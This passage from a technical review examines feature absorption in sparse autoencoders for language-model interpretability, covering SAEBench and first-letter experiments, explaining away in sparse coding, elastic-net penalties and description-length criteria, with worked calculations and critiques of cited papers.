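The Gemma Scope autoencoders all use JumpReLU, a design in which a latent fires only above a learned threshold. To check other designs and models, Chanin and colleagues trained L1-penalized autoencoders on the first eight layers of two small models, Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and top-k autoencoders on the Llama model. They found absorption in these too, so the effect isn't peculiar to Gemma Scope, but they trained too few autoencoders to compare the designs.

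*SAEBench* compares over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, all trained on the same data in the same order. On Gemma 2 2B, going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries. Absorption also increased with width in Gemma Scope dictionaries of up to a million latents, on both the 2B and 9B models. All widths had the same amount of training data, so wider dictionaries may show more absorption simply because their latents were less well trained.

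Wider dictionaries gave better reconstruction and more accurate automatic descriptions of their latents. Researchers who choose a dictionary by these common measures will therefore tend to choose one with more absorption.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang and colleagues repeated the first-letter task on 36 of the *SAEBench* autoencoders, using 168,964 tokens. They counted a token as absorbed only if all of the letter's latents were off and another latent supplied at least 40% of the letter direction. The average absorption rate was 22–32% in top-k autoencoders with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40. It was at most 2.4% in every top-k autoencoder with an L0 of 160 or more.

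Judging by these figures alone, one could almost eliminate absorption by allowing more active latents. But the letter's latent then fails in a different way. For the same 65,000-latent dictionaries, Zhang and colleagues report the following averages over the 26 letters, where a child's latent is one with at least half of its tokens in the letter:

| Measure | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
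| Tokens on which a child's latent fires but the letter's latents do not | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Probability that the letter's latent fires when a child's latent does | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Precision of the letter's main latent | 80% | 42% | 16% |
| F1 score of the letter's main latent | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Letters for which that latent fires on at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 640, the latent almost never fails to fire when it should, but only because it fires on most words starting with any of about nine letters. Chanin and colleagues had found the same trade-off between precision and recall in Gemma Scope, where average F1 was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also depended on the letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. Their conclusion that no width or L0 solves the problem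 has held up, although a high L0 can nearly remove absorption while producing many false positives.

The two later studies differ on ReLU autoencoders, the basic design with an L1 penalty. *SAEBench* ranks them worst of the seven designs on absorption, whereas Zhang and colleagues found rates of at most 7.8%, well below the highest rates in top-k autoencoders. The difference probably comes from the metrics. Zhang and colleagues report that at an L0 below about 50, the ReLU autoencoders have no latent that really represents the letter, and the closest latents fire on as few as 9% of its words. If many latents each supply a little of the letter direction, the *SAEBench* score will be high, but no single latent will reach 40%. A dictionary can therefore have a low absorption rate even though it has lost the general concept more completely than one with absorption.

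### Which latents take over

In the 2024 account, absorption occurs when a child's latent fires in place of its parent's. Zhang and colleagues found that the absorbing latents often don't represent children in the strict sense. In a top-k autoencoder with 4,000 latents, the main S latent missed 682 test tokens that start with S, and 486 of these met the criterion for absorption. One latent accounted for 306 of the 486. It fires on the letter sequence "st", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. The rest contain "st" elsewhere, as in "RestController".

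Other absorbing latents respond to a word together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause". The spelling of "home" implies the first letter H, but its meaning doesn't, since "zuhause" starts with Z. In the six top-k autoencoders with the most absorption, about half of the absorbing latents' tokens didn't start with the letter being absorbed.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. As evidence, they report that none of 7,067 absorbing latents lies inside the corresponding letter's latent. They count one latent as inside another if the second fires on at least 70% of the first one's tokens. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because absorption itself stops the letter's latent from firing on those tokens. A latent for "short" could fail this test even though every token it detects starts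 with S. Tokens that activate an absorbing latent but don't start with the letter are better evidence, because they don't depend on whether the letter's latent fires.

In the toy experiments, absorption weakened when the child could appear without the parent, even in just 5% of cases. In Gemma 2, the "st" latent takes over from the S latent even though it appears without an initial S in 44% of cases. This widens the range of concepts at risk, so a monitor for a broad category could lose cases to latents for topics that only partly fall within it.

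Absorption is also spread across many latents. In the 65,000-latent top-k dictionary at an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and 26 of them accounted for half of the absorbed tokens.

The toy model and the top-k autoencoders also switch off the letter's latent differently. In the toy model, the latent's encoder learned a negative component for the child. In the top-k autoencoders, Zhang and colleagues found that the encoder often still responds to the letter, but other latents respond more strongly and take the available places. With 20 places, the letter's latent had a positive score on 85–96% of the tokens where only a child's latent fired, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. However, it usually ranked far below the cutoff. With 80 or more places, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900. A monitor could read these scores before the top-k step discards them, but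 it would need its own threshold.

Many misses are not caused by absorption. Zhang and colleagues also looked at the narrowest latent that covers most tokens starting with a given letter, and only 19% of the tokens it missed were absorbed. Some of the others are words whose first letter the model encodes weakly. For example, the B latent misses Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber". Of the 84 such verbs that the probe classified correctly and the latent missed, only one was absorbed. Low recall can therefore be a reason to look for absorption, but it doesn't show how much absorption there is.

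### From spelling to meaning

Nothing in the mechanism is specific to letters. *SAEBench* gives "pig" and "mammal", or "red" and "colour", as pairs that should produce absorption in the same way. Spelling is still an unusual test case, because a single token determines its own first letter and large dictionaries contain many latents for single words, so unusually many latents could absorb a letter. By contrast, whether a passage is deceptive depends on many tokens and on context. There may be fewer specific latents that could absorb a general deception latent, or just as many that are harder to recognise.

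An absorption rate also depends on the label the researcher chose. Even for letters, Zhang and colleagues found that the latent closely matched the human concept in only 5% of 936 combinations of autoencoder and letter. The typical latent meant something more like "this letter occurs near the start", so the latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Choosing a label is much harder for a concept such as deception, where people disagree about individual cases.

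Researchers still rely heavily on the spelling task. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a hierarchical design, measures absorption with the same first-letter set-up. Zhang and colleagues found that absorption can be measured without a probe, by counting tokens on which a child's latent fires and the parent's doesn't. Across top-k autoencoders, this count correlated at 0.975 with the probe-based measure. The count makes it easier to test for absorption in other concepts, but those tests still need labels.

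Zhang and colleagues also tested hierarchies of meaning directly, using hand-written word lists such as weekdays and months, which belong to broader groups such as time. In 60% of the comparisons, neither the latent for the list nor the latent for its group lay inside the other. For random subsets of the group, matched in size to the list, the figure was 13%. Only 12% of the comparisons showed the proper hierarchy. These results suggest that dictionaries distort hierarchies of meaning as well, but the 60% isn't an absorption rate, because latents can fail to nest for other reasons. The test also used the words as isolated tokens, without surrounding text.

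*HiPACE*, by Zhang and colleagues at Hubei University, covers more categories. It compares families of nouns from WordNet, a lexical database, with the latents of the small language model Pythia-160m. Its main statistic measures whether decoder directions lie closer to the family's shared direction or to those of its members. This statistic doesn't show whether the general latent stays off when a member appears, so it can't confirm or refute the spelling results. The researchers had planned to score individual examples, but found that the number of members in a family dominated those scores. First-letter tests largely avoid this problem because they can use thousands of words for each letter.

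The closest semantic parallel comes from images. Grandien and colleagues trained autoencoders on the outputs of three image encoders. They had no labels for the latents, so they built hierarchies from latents that tended to fire together. This method leaves out any parent whose latent is usually off when the child's is on, so it can't show how common complete absorption is. In the remaining pairs, the parent's latent in standard top-k autoencoders was often weaker than the child's, and its strength had little relation to the child's. They call this soft absorption, and it resembles the partial absorption in the toy model. They acknowledge that some of it may be legitimate, because an image can be clearer evidence for the child than for the parent, as with the tennis racket.

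## Explaining away and redundant causes

It is sometimes correct to turn one detector down because another has fired. Suppose that on a given night a house has a 1% chance of a burglary and a 2% chance of an earthquake, that the two are independent, and that either one always sets off the alarm, which nothing else does. The alarm rings with probability $1 - 0.99 \times 0.98 = 0.0298$, so

$$P(\text{burglary} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.01}{0.0298} \approx 0.34$$

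Then the radio reports an earthquake. The earthquake would have set off the alarm on its own, so the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary, and the probability of a burglary returns to 1%. This effect, in which evidence for one cause of an observation lowers the probability of another, is called explaining away. Druzdzel and Henrion, in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (1993, online 2013), credit the idea to Henrion (1986) and Judea Pearl (1988).

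### When one cause should lower another

Confirming one cause can also make another more likely, as Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, point out. Which way the probability moves depends on how the causes combine. Henrion and Druzdzel (1990, online 2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, give the exact condition for two causes $A$ and $B$ that are independent beforehand and an effect $C$ that someone has observed. Learning $A$ lowers the probability of $B$ if and only if

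$$P(C \mid A, B)\, P(C \mid \bar A, \bar B) < P(C \mid A, \bar B)\, P(C \mid \bar A, B)$$

where a bar means that the cause is absent. For the alarm, the left side is $1 \times 0$ and the right side is $1 \times 1$, so the condition holds. Their counterexample is a fire, which needs both flammable material and an ignition source. If smoke has a 90% chance when both are present and a 10% chance otherwise, the left side is 0.09 and the right side only 0.01. Someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material should become more confident that there was an ignition source.

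Henrion and Druzdzel also asked people to reason aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, either from a cold or from a cat allergy. Most subjects said that paw prints on the furniture made a cold less likely, and that a barking dog next door made it more likely again, since the dog could have left the prints. Both judgments are consistent with probability theory. With the paper's numbers, the probability of a cold rises from 8% to 52% after the sneeze, falls to about 27% after the paw prints, and rises to 44% after the barking.

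An unknown third cause can reverse explaining away. Druzdzel and Henrion construct a case in which $A$ explains away $B$ when a third cause is known to be present or known to be absent, but raises the probability of $B$ when the third cause has a 50% chance of being present. This can't happen if each cause has its own independent chance of producing the effect, which is the usual model for alarms and sneezes.

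Wellman and Henrion add that this kind of reasoning justifies Occam's razor, because a search for diagnoses can drop other causes once one accounts for the evidence. But dropping a cause goes further than lowering its probability. When the alarm rings and nobody has heard the radio, the probability is 66% for an earthquake alone, 33% for a burglary alone, and less than 1% for both. A method that returns only the best explanation, as sparse coding does, would report no burglary, although the chance of one is about a third.

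### Sparse coding as a search for causes

Sparse coding is older than the sparse autoencoder and optimizes the activations for each input separately, without an encoder. Olshausen and Field (1997) used it in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* to model how cells in the visual cortex respond to natural images.

One can derive its loss from a story about causes. Suppose each cause $i$ is present at some strength $a_i \geq 0$ and adds $a_i d_i$ to the input $x$, and that Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ comes on top. Suppose also that the strengths are independent, with small values more probable than large ones, so that each has a prior probability density proportional to $e^{-\alpha a_i}$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of strengths given the input is

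$$p(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big\lVert x - \textstyle\sum_i a_i d_i \big\rVert_2^2\Big)\; \prod_i e^{-\alpha a_i}$$

Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ turns the search for the most probable strengths into the search for the minimum of

$$\big\lVert x - \textstyle\sum_i a_i d_i \big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i, \qquad \lambda = 2\sigma^2\alpha$$

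This is the autoencoder's loss for one input. The L1 penalty is the logarithm of the prior, and it is a sum because the causes are independent, which makes the prior a product. The causes are independent only before the input is known. Afterwards, evidence for one cause can make another less likely, as news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely once the alarm has rung.

The competition is visible in the solution. If all directions have length 1, the best strength for cause $j$, given the strengths of the others, is

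$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\;\; d_j \cdot x \;-\; \sum_{i \neq j} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, a_i \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)$$

The first term is the evidence for cause $j$. The second subtracts the part of that evidence that other active causes already explain, in proportion to how much their directions overlap with $d_j$. For example, if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the input equals $d_1$, and $\lambda = 0.1$, the causes have separate scores of 1 and 0.8, so both look present. But the first settles at 0.95, which accounts for 0.76 of the second one's score. After the threshold of 0.05 is subtracted, the second has $-0.01$ left and becomes inactive. Olshausen and Field describe this effect more generally. When directions overlap, a sparse code uses only the ones needed to represent the input, so its response is no longer linear.

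### Parents as rival causes

Explaining away was right for the alarm because burglaries and earthquakes are independent, whereas a parent concept and its child are not. Suppose someone lists "burglary" and "burglary through a window" as two independent causes of the alarm. On learning that a burglar came through the window, they would lower the probability of a burglary back to its base rate, when they should raise it to 100%.

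The independent prior in sparse coding has the same fault. In the earlier example, 25% of inputs contain an animal and 5% contain a bird. Every input that contains a bird also contains an animal, so adding "animal" to an explanation that already includes "bird" should not lower its probability. The independent prior multiplies that probability by 0.25.

Absorption partly repairs this mismatch. If the "animal" latent fires only on animals other than birds, the two latents never fire together, which is closer to independence than always firing together. One can check this by counting only whether each latent is on and multiplying the frequencies as if the latents were independent:

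| Input | True frequency | Independent prior, separate latents | Independent prior, full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 75% | 71.25% | 76% |
| Animal other than a bird | 20% | 23.75% | 19% |
| Bird | 5% | 1.25% | 4% |
| Combination that never occurs | 0% | 3.75% | 1% |

With separate latents, an independent prior gives birds a quarter of their true frequency and assigns a probability of 3.75% to birds that aren't animals. With full absorption, every probability it assigns is within about a percentage point of the true frequency. The dictionary that has lost part of its general concept is therefore the better model of the data under this prior. An L1 penalty also favors that dictionary, although it doesn't fit these frequencies, because it penalizes how strongly latents activate rather than whether they activate.

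### Inference and learning

Explaining away and absorption occur at different stages. A "bird" latent would explain away an "animal" latent during inference, when the dictionary is fixed and the causes compete to explain one input. Absorption occurs during learning, when the directions themselves change to lower the loss over the whole dataset.

If the dictionary is correct, inference alone does not suppress the parent. Let the directions for "animal" and "bird" be $f_1$ and $f_2$, at right angles as before. Because they don't overlap, the subtraction in the formula is zero. For a bird, with $\lambda = 0.1$, both causes get a strength of 0.95. The independent prior penalizes both, but dropping "animal" would leave its whole direction unexplained, adding far more error than the penalty it would save. The strength of "animal" would fall to zero only at $\lambda \geq 2$, where it would also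 be zero for dogs.

Learning can reach a lower loss by moving the child's direction to $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so that one latent covers a whole bird. This is the better solution in the two-concept proof. The parent and child directions now have a cosine similarity of 0.71. For a bird, the child's strength is 1.36, which accounts for 0.96 of the parent's score of 1. The remaining 0.04 is below the threshold, so the parent switches off.

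The second calculation is a correct instance of explaining away. Given that dictionary, the "bird" latent already supplies the "animal" direction, and adding it again would make the reconstruction worse. The mistake happened earlier, when learning built "animal" into the direction for "bird". More accurate inference would therefore switch the parent's latent off more reliably instead of restoring it.

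The parent's direction can still be useful when its latent is off. In this example, the dot product of a bird's activations with $f_1$ is 1, the same as for a dog, so a monitor that used the dot product directly, without the competition, would detect the parent concept in both. With thousands of overlapping directions, it would also pick up other concepts, which the competition is meant to prevent.

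### What a single pass can explain away

A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes each latent's score from the input in one step, regardless of which other latents are active, so the latents don't compete to explain the input as causes do in explaining away. In *Bayesian Networks*, Pearl and Russell (2000) considered explaining away especially difficult to model naturally in neural networks.

The simplest encoder, with tied weights, can't explain away at all. It takes the dot product of each direction with the input and applies a threshold. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, write that the same procedure in regression "totally ignores the dependence between predictors". In the example with scores of 1 and 0.8, both latents would fire.

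An untied encoder can do better by learning the subtraction in advance. The absorbing encoder in the two-concept proof does this. Its row for the parent, $f_1 - f_2$, switches the parent's latent off for a bird, just as full competition would. But the subtraction is a fixed weight, so it responds to the child's direction in the input whether or not the child's latent has fired.

Fixed weights are not enough when there are more causes than dimensions. Suppose a dictionary has units for "red" and "round", at right angles, and a third unit halfway between them for things that are both. The sparsest exact code uses the third unit for equal amounts of redness and roundness, and the "red" or "round" unit for any excess. The third unit's strength is then $\sqrt{2}$ times the smaller of the two amounts. No single weighted sum with a threshold can compute that. The unit must stay off for redness alone,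 however strong, so its weight on "red" can't be positive, and the same goes for "round". It could then fire on a red, round object only if its bias were positive, but then it would also fire on an empty input.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that when causes outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active at once, a one-step encoder can't recover every sparse code, even where compressed sensing theory guarantees that a slower method could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. The theorem covers all possible sparse codes, so an encoder might still do well on the inputs that occur in practice.

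Their experiments suggest that the standard encoder often does somewhat worse. In one experiment, they gave every method the true dictionary, so any errors came from inference. The data had 16 causes in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between the true and inferred strengths. An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder, and optimizing the strengths separately for each input scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, full sparse coding beat the standard autoencoder by about 10% on both the strengths and the directions.

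O'Neill and colleagues then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 small. They had one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict where it fires. The median F1 score was 0.83 with the hidden-layer encoder and about 0.6 with both the standard encoder and a competitive algorithm that runs 100 steps of inference. The competitive algorithm's low score is only weak evidence against competition, because the researchers hadn't tuned it for data on this scale. The hidden layer's higher score isn't evidence of less absorption, because the test used only a handful of inputs on which each latent was on or off, and these will seldom include the one word that a general latent misses. The causes in the synthetic data were uncorrelated, so those experiments had no parents or children.

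In a top-k autoencoder, latents compete for k active slots, but the encoder ranks their scores without subtracting what the top latent already accounts for. Two latents with scores of 1 and 0.8 can therefore both be selected even if the second accounts for nothing that the first doesn't, unless training has built a suitable subtraction into the weights.

### Nearly identical directions

A parent and a child carry different information, but two latents can also be redundant simply because they have almost the same direction. Zou and Hastie studied the equivalent problem in linear regression, where the predictors correspond to the directions and their coefficients to the activations. They wrote that the lasso, which is regression with an L1 penalty, tends to select one predictor from a highly correlated group and "does not care which one is selected".

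The reason is easiest to see with two identical directions that must supply a total strength of 1. Strengths of 1 and 0, of 0.7 and 0.3, or of 0.5 and 0.5 all give the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty, so the lasso has no unique solution. Squaring the strengths breaks the tie: the sums of squares are 1, 0.58 and 0.5, and the even split wins. Zou and Hastie's elastic net adds such a term to the penalty,

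$$\lambda_1 \sum_i |a_i| + \lambda_2 \sum_i a_i^2$$

which keeps many coefficients at exactly zero but gives identical predictors equal weight. For predictors that are only similar, they prove a bound on the difference. If $i$ and $j$ have correlation $\rho$ and coefficients of the same sign, then in the basic version of the method

$$\frac{|a_i - a_j|}{\lVert y \rVert_1} \leq \frac{1}{\lambda_2}\sqrt{2(1 - \rho)}$$

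where $y$ is the quantity to be predicted. The square root is 0.45 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99, so the coefficients must draw together as the predictors do.

Their motivating example was genetics, where a study might measure thousands of genes in fewer than 100 samples. Genes in the same biological pathway are often highly correlated, so a method that reports only one of them is a poor fit for a biologist who wants the whole pathway. Someone monitoring a language model could have the same problem with two near-duplicate latents for deception. If the code can use either one, watching only the first would miss the cases where it uses the second, even if nothing in the text explains the choice. This is easier to fix than absorption, because the two decoder directions are almost the same and a search for similar directions would find the pair. Such a search would be less likely to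 find absorption, since in the Gemma 2 example the latent for "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S.

The elastic net might seem to be a remedy for absorption too, since it keeps both members of a pair. A calculation with the dictionaries from the two-concept proof suggests that it would be a partial one. With decoder columns of length 1 and an amount of absorption $\delta$, a bird has strengths of $1 - \delta$ and $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, and the sum of their squares is

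$$(1 - \delta)^2 + 1 + \delta^2 = 2 - 2\delta + 2\delta^2$$

The squared term is 2 with no absorption, 2 with full absorption and 1.5 halfway between, so it is lowest at half absorption, while the L1 term is still lowest at full absorption. If the two have equal weight, their total is lowest at a $\delta$ of about 0.62, and the "animal" latent fires on birds at 0.38 of its normal strength. A monitor with a low threshold would detect that. But the elastic net spreads the shared direction across both latents because it penalizes both in the same way, and it has no term to represent that one concept implies the other.

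### Priors that allow dependence

A prior could instead include the implication. Given the true joint frequencies, it would assign probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% to the three kinds of input in the table above, whether the latents were separate or one had absorbed part of the other. Absorption would lose its advantage, but separate latents would not gain one. To favour the general concept, the objective has to reward it in some other way, as tree-structured penalties do by tying the use of a child to the use of its parent.

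Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, tested a different kind of dependence. An image model divides a picture into patches and computes activations for each. A standard autoencoder adds up its loss patch by patch, so shuffling the patches of an image leaves the loss unchanged. Its prior therefore treats neighbouring patches as independent, even though real objects cover many adjacent patches. They found that latents trained without information about which patches are adjacent often have holes, meaning that a latent for an object fails to fire on some patches inside it.

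Their alternative splits each patch's code into a smooth part, which is penalized more when it differs from its neighbours, and a local part, meant for edges and small objects, which is penalized more when it resembles them. On synthetic data with known concepts, this improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings. On activations from the image model DINOv2, the latents matched concepts better with all four sparsity methods tested. Reconstruction got worse, mostly in fine spatial detail. The synthetic result is less surprising, because the data came from a model with the same smooth and local parts that the prior assumes.

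The change could reduce absorption in some images. If an "animal" latent is active all around a beak, the prior now penalizes turning it off at the beak, even if a "beak" latent could supply the missing direction. But the prior links each latent only to itself across patches and still treats different latents as independent. In a picture where a bird fills every patch, the "animal" latent could therefore stay off everywhere without reducing the smoothness that the prior rewards.

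## Counting bits instead of active features

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing sparse autoencoders by description length instead of L0. Among the autoencoders that reconstruct a model's activations to within a fixed tolerance, they pick the one with the shortest two-part code. Since an "animal" latent that always fires with "bird" adds no information, one might expect this rule to remove the incentive for absorption. Their simplest formula does not, because it still charges for each active latent:

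$$\text{description length} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Here $D$ is the width of the dictionary, so $\log_2 D$ bits identify an active latent, and $B$ is the number of bits for its strength. The formula leaves out the decoder, which the sender transmits only once. It ranks dictionaries of equal width and precision exactly as L0 does, but it also penalizes width.

### Sending GPT-2's activations

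Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to an open-source autoencoder for GPT-2 small, with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per strength, each active latent costs about 21.6 bits. Doubling the width would add one bit per active latent, so it would shorten the code only if L0 fell to 62 or lower. They compare this autoencoder with two extremes:

| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
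|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | $65 \times (7 + \log_2 25{,}000)$ | 1,405 |
| GPT-2's activations, sent directly | $768 \times 7$ | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens | $7 \times 128 \log_2 50{,}257$ | 13,993 |

The last figure doesn't follow from the formula. Naming one of the possible sequences takes 1,999 bits, and the formula adds 7 bits for the strength, for a total of 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues multiplied by 7 instead. One of them confirmed this in a comment on the longer online version, and noted that even 1,999 bits is more than the autoencoder's 1,405. After the correction, the autoencoder still has the shortest code, but the sparse extreme now takes fewer bits than sending the activations directly. The comparison also favours the autoencoder because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance, whereas the other two codes are exact,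 as the paper acknowledges.

A bigger problem with the sparse extreme is that the simple formula leaves out the bits needed to describe the decoder, which a full two-part code would include. A dictionary that memorised a dataset of a billion tokens would need only a billion latents, not one for every possible sequence, and about 30 bits would be enough to name one. By that count, memorising the data would easily beat the autoencoder, even though the decoder would need 768 numbers for every token, as many as the activations themselves.

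### Strokes and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained batch top-k autoencoders with different widths and sparsities on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and compared those with the same test error. They rounded each latent's strength to about 5 bits, which barely changed the error, and added up the entropies of the latents.

Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 had long codes because each image required sending many activation strengths. Their latents showed small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. Very wide dictionaries with a low L0 also had long codes, because identifying each active latent took more bits. Their latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest code came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose latents showed longer strokes that several digits share.

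This is good evidence that counting bits can discourage units that are too specific, because L0 alone would have selected the near-copies of whole digits. The shortest code instead used strokes, which are reusable parts of digits. But a stroke is not a broader category that includes digits, as "animal" includes "bird", so the experiment doesn't show whether the shortest code would include a unit for a general category whose members already have their own units.

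### Two overlapping concepts

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare two dictionaries for concepts $A$ and $B$, which sometimes occur together. One dictionary has a latent for each concept. The other has three latents that never fire together, for $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both at once. The three-latent dictionary always has the lower L0, because it uses one latent instead of two when both concepts are present. They consider this undesirable feature splitting, since the third latent introduces no new concept.

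When description length is measured in bits, the better dictionary depends on how often the concepts occur together. Suppose each concept is present in 10% of inputs, and the code treats the latents as independent. The two-latent dictionary then needs 0.938 bits per input. The three-latent dictionary needs 0.954 bits if the concepts are independent and so occur together in 1% of inputs, but 0.859 bits if they occur together in 5%. The two dictionaries need the same number of bits when the concepts occur together in about 2.5% of inputs. Minimizing description length therefore prevents splitting when the concepts are weakly correlated, whereas minimizing L0 always encourages it.

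A parent concept $A$ and its child $B$ are at the other end of the range, because $B$ never occurs without $A$. The latent for "$B$ without $A$" then has nothing to detect, and the remaining two latents, for "$A$ and $B$" and "$A$ without $B$", form the absorbing dictionary. So the rule that keeps weakly correlated concepts from being split does little to protect a general concept.

### Birds and other animals

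Ayonrinde and colleagues use animals and birds to argue for dictionaries with an explicit hierarchy. Let 10% of inputs contain an animal and 4% a bird, and count only the bits that record which latents are on. Separate latents for "animal" and "bird", with an independent code, cost

$$H(0.10) + H(0.04) \approx 0.711 \text{ bits}$$

per input. The absorbing dictionary has latents for "bird" and "animal but not bird", and costs

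$$H(0.06) + H(0.04) \approx 0.570 \text{ bits}$$

The paper's alternative is a tree code. It first records whether there is an animal, and only if there is one does it record whether the animal is a bird. Since 40% of animals here are birds, the cost is

$$H(0.10) + 0.10 \times H(0.4) \approx 0.566 \text{ bits}$$

The tree code is the shortest of the three, although two latents are on for every bird. The paper gives the tree code's L0 as $p_A + p_{B|A}$, which would be 0.50 here, but the expected number of active latents is $p_A + p_B$, or 0.14. The error doesn't affect the argument, because 0.14 is still more than the absorbing dictionary's 0.10.

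Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that description length rewards hierarchical structure and L0 does not. Their formulas also support a less favourable reading that they do not offer. The tree's description is shorter than the absorbing dictionary's by less than 0.004 bits, about 0.6%. Nearly all of the saving over separate latents comes from not using bits twice to encode the fact that a bird is an animal, and absorption achieves 97% of that saving without a tree.

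Even the small remaining advantage does not depend on having a unit for "animal". Consider a single code for three exclusive outcomes: no animal, another animal, and a bird. Its cost is the entropy of the probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, which is also 0.566 bits:

| Code | Expected number of active latents | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", independent | 0.14 | 0.711 |
| "Bird" and "animal but not bird", independent | 0.10 | 0.570 |
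| Tree: "animal", then "bird" | 0.14 | 0.566 |
| Three exclusive outcomes | 0.10 | 0.566 |

The last two rows are equal for any probabilities, because the entropy of a set of outcomes doesn't depend on the order in which a code distinguishes them. A code could first record whether there is a bird, then record whether there is another animal only if there is no bird. That code fits the absorbing dictionary and also uses 0.566 bits, so minimizing bits doesn't guarantee a unit for the general concept.

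If the code can use dependence between latents, description length doesn't determine a unique explanation, even for two concepts. Two dictionaries can have the same description length even though only one has a latent that fires on every animal. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) claims that using description length ensures a unique explanation, which doesn't hold in this case. It also claims that description length reduces undesired splitting and gives a principled choice of width.

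A code that treats latents as independent favours absorption over separate latents, as L0 does, unless the parent concept is very common. If 90% of inputs contained an animal and 30% a bird, absorption would leave the animal latent firing on 60% of inputs. Recording its state would take 0.97 bits per input, compared with 0.47 if it fired on every animal, so separate latents would have the shorter code. Few latents in a sparse dictionary fire that often.

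Some recent work uses the language of compression but still counts latents or their strengths. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the L1 penalty as its measure of rate, the term in information theory for the cost of a message. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use L0 and treat the decoder as free. In a simplified model with orthogonal concepts, they prove that if every latent represents exactly one concept, then

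$$\text{L0} + \text{reconstruction error} = \text{average number of concepts present}$$

With the animals and birds above, the right-hand side is 0.14. A dictionary can represent both concepts, with an L0 of 0.14 and no error, or drop "bird", with an L0 of 0.10 and an error of 0.04. The absorbing dictionary has an L0 of 0.10 and no error, which no dictionary with one concept per latent can match. They conclude that making latents purer without raising L0 or error requires different training data. That conclusion depends on using L0, because keeping "animal" as a separate latent adds 0.04 to L0 but adds no bits under a tree code.

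### Latents that a person can understand separately

Ayonrinde and colleagues don't simply want the shortest code. A powerful nonlinear decoder could compress the activations further, but the effect of one latent would then depend on which others were active. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, far too many for anyone to study. They therefore add a requirement called independent additivity. If $e(z)$ is the explanation of a set of activations and $z_i$ is the contribution of latent $i$, then

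$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

Someone who understands each active latent separately should understand them together. A linear decoder meets this requirement automatically, because each latent adds its own vector to the reconstruction. The paper also allows trees in which a child latent can fire only if its parent does, on the grounds that a person can understand each tree as a unit.

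Independent additivity does not rule out absorption, because it constrains only what a latent contributes when active, not what its inactivity means. The latents "bird" and "animal but not bird" each add a fixed vector, and someone can understand either without the other if the labels are right. The error occurs when a researcher labels the second latent "animal" and concludes that no animal is present when it is inactive.

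Ayonrinde and colleagues also infer from the requirement that the total description length is the sum of the individual latents' description lengths. For a dictionary without a tree, this is the independent code, under which absorption takes fewer bits than separate latents. A tree avoids this by counting the child's bits only when the parent is active. However, they say in the longer version of their paper that the encoder and decoder need the same tree structure, because otherwise it would be hard to identify which latents depend on which. Changing only how bits are counted after training would not change an ordinary autoencoder's latents.

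### Strengths and shared directions

The figures for animals and birds don't include the bits needed to encode strengths. At 7 bits per strength, as in the GPT-2 comparison, strengths add an average of 0.70 bits per input for the absorbing dictionary and 0.98 for the tree, bringing the totals to 1.27 and 1.55 bits. Absorption uses fewer bits in total than the tree if each extra strength takes more than about 0.09 bits.

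That calculation is slightly biased against the tree code. If the strengths of "animal" and "bird" always rise and fall together, a tree code could send one number and predict the other from it. If they vary independently, the absorbing dictionary can't reproduce both with one number, so it must accept some error or use the parent's latent as a correction, as in the toy example of partial absorption. The usual method counts the bits for each strength separately, so it favors absorption whenever one strength is enough for an acceptable reconstruction.

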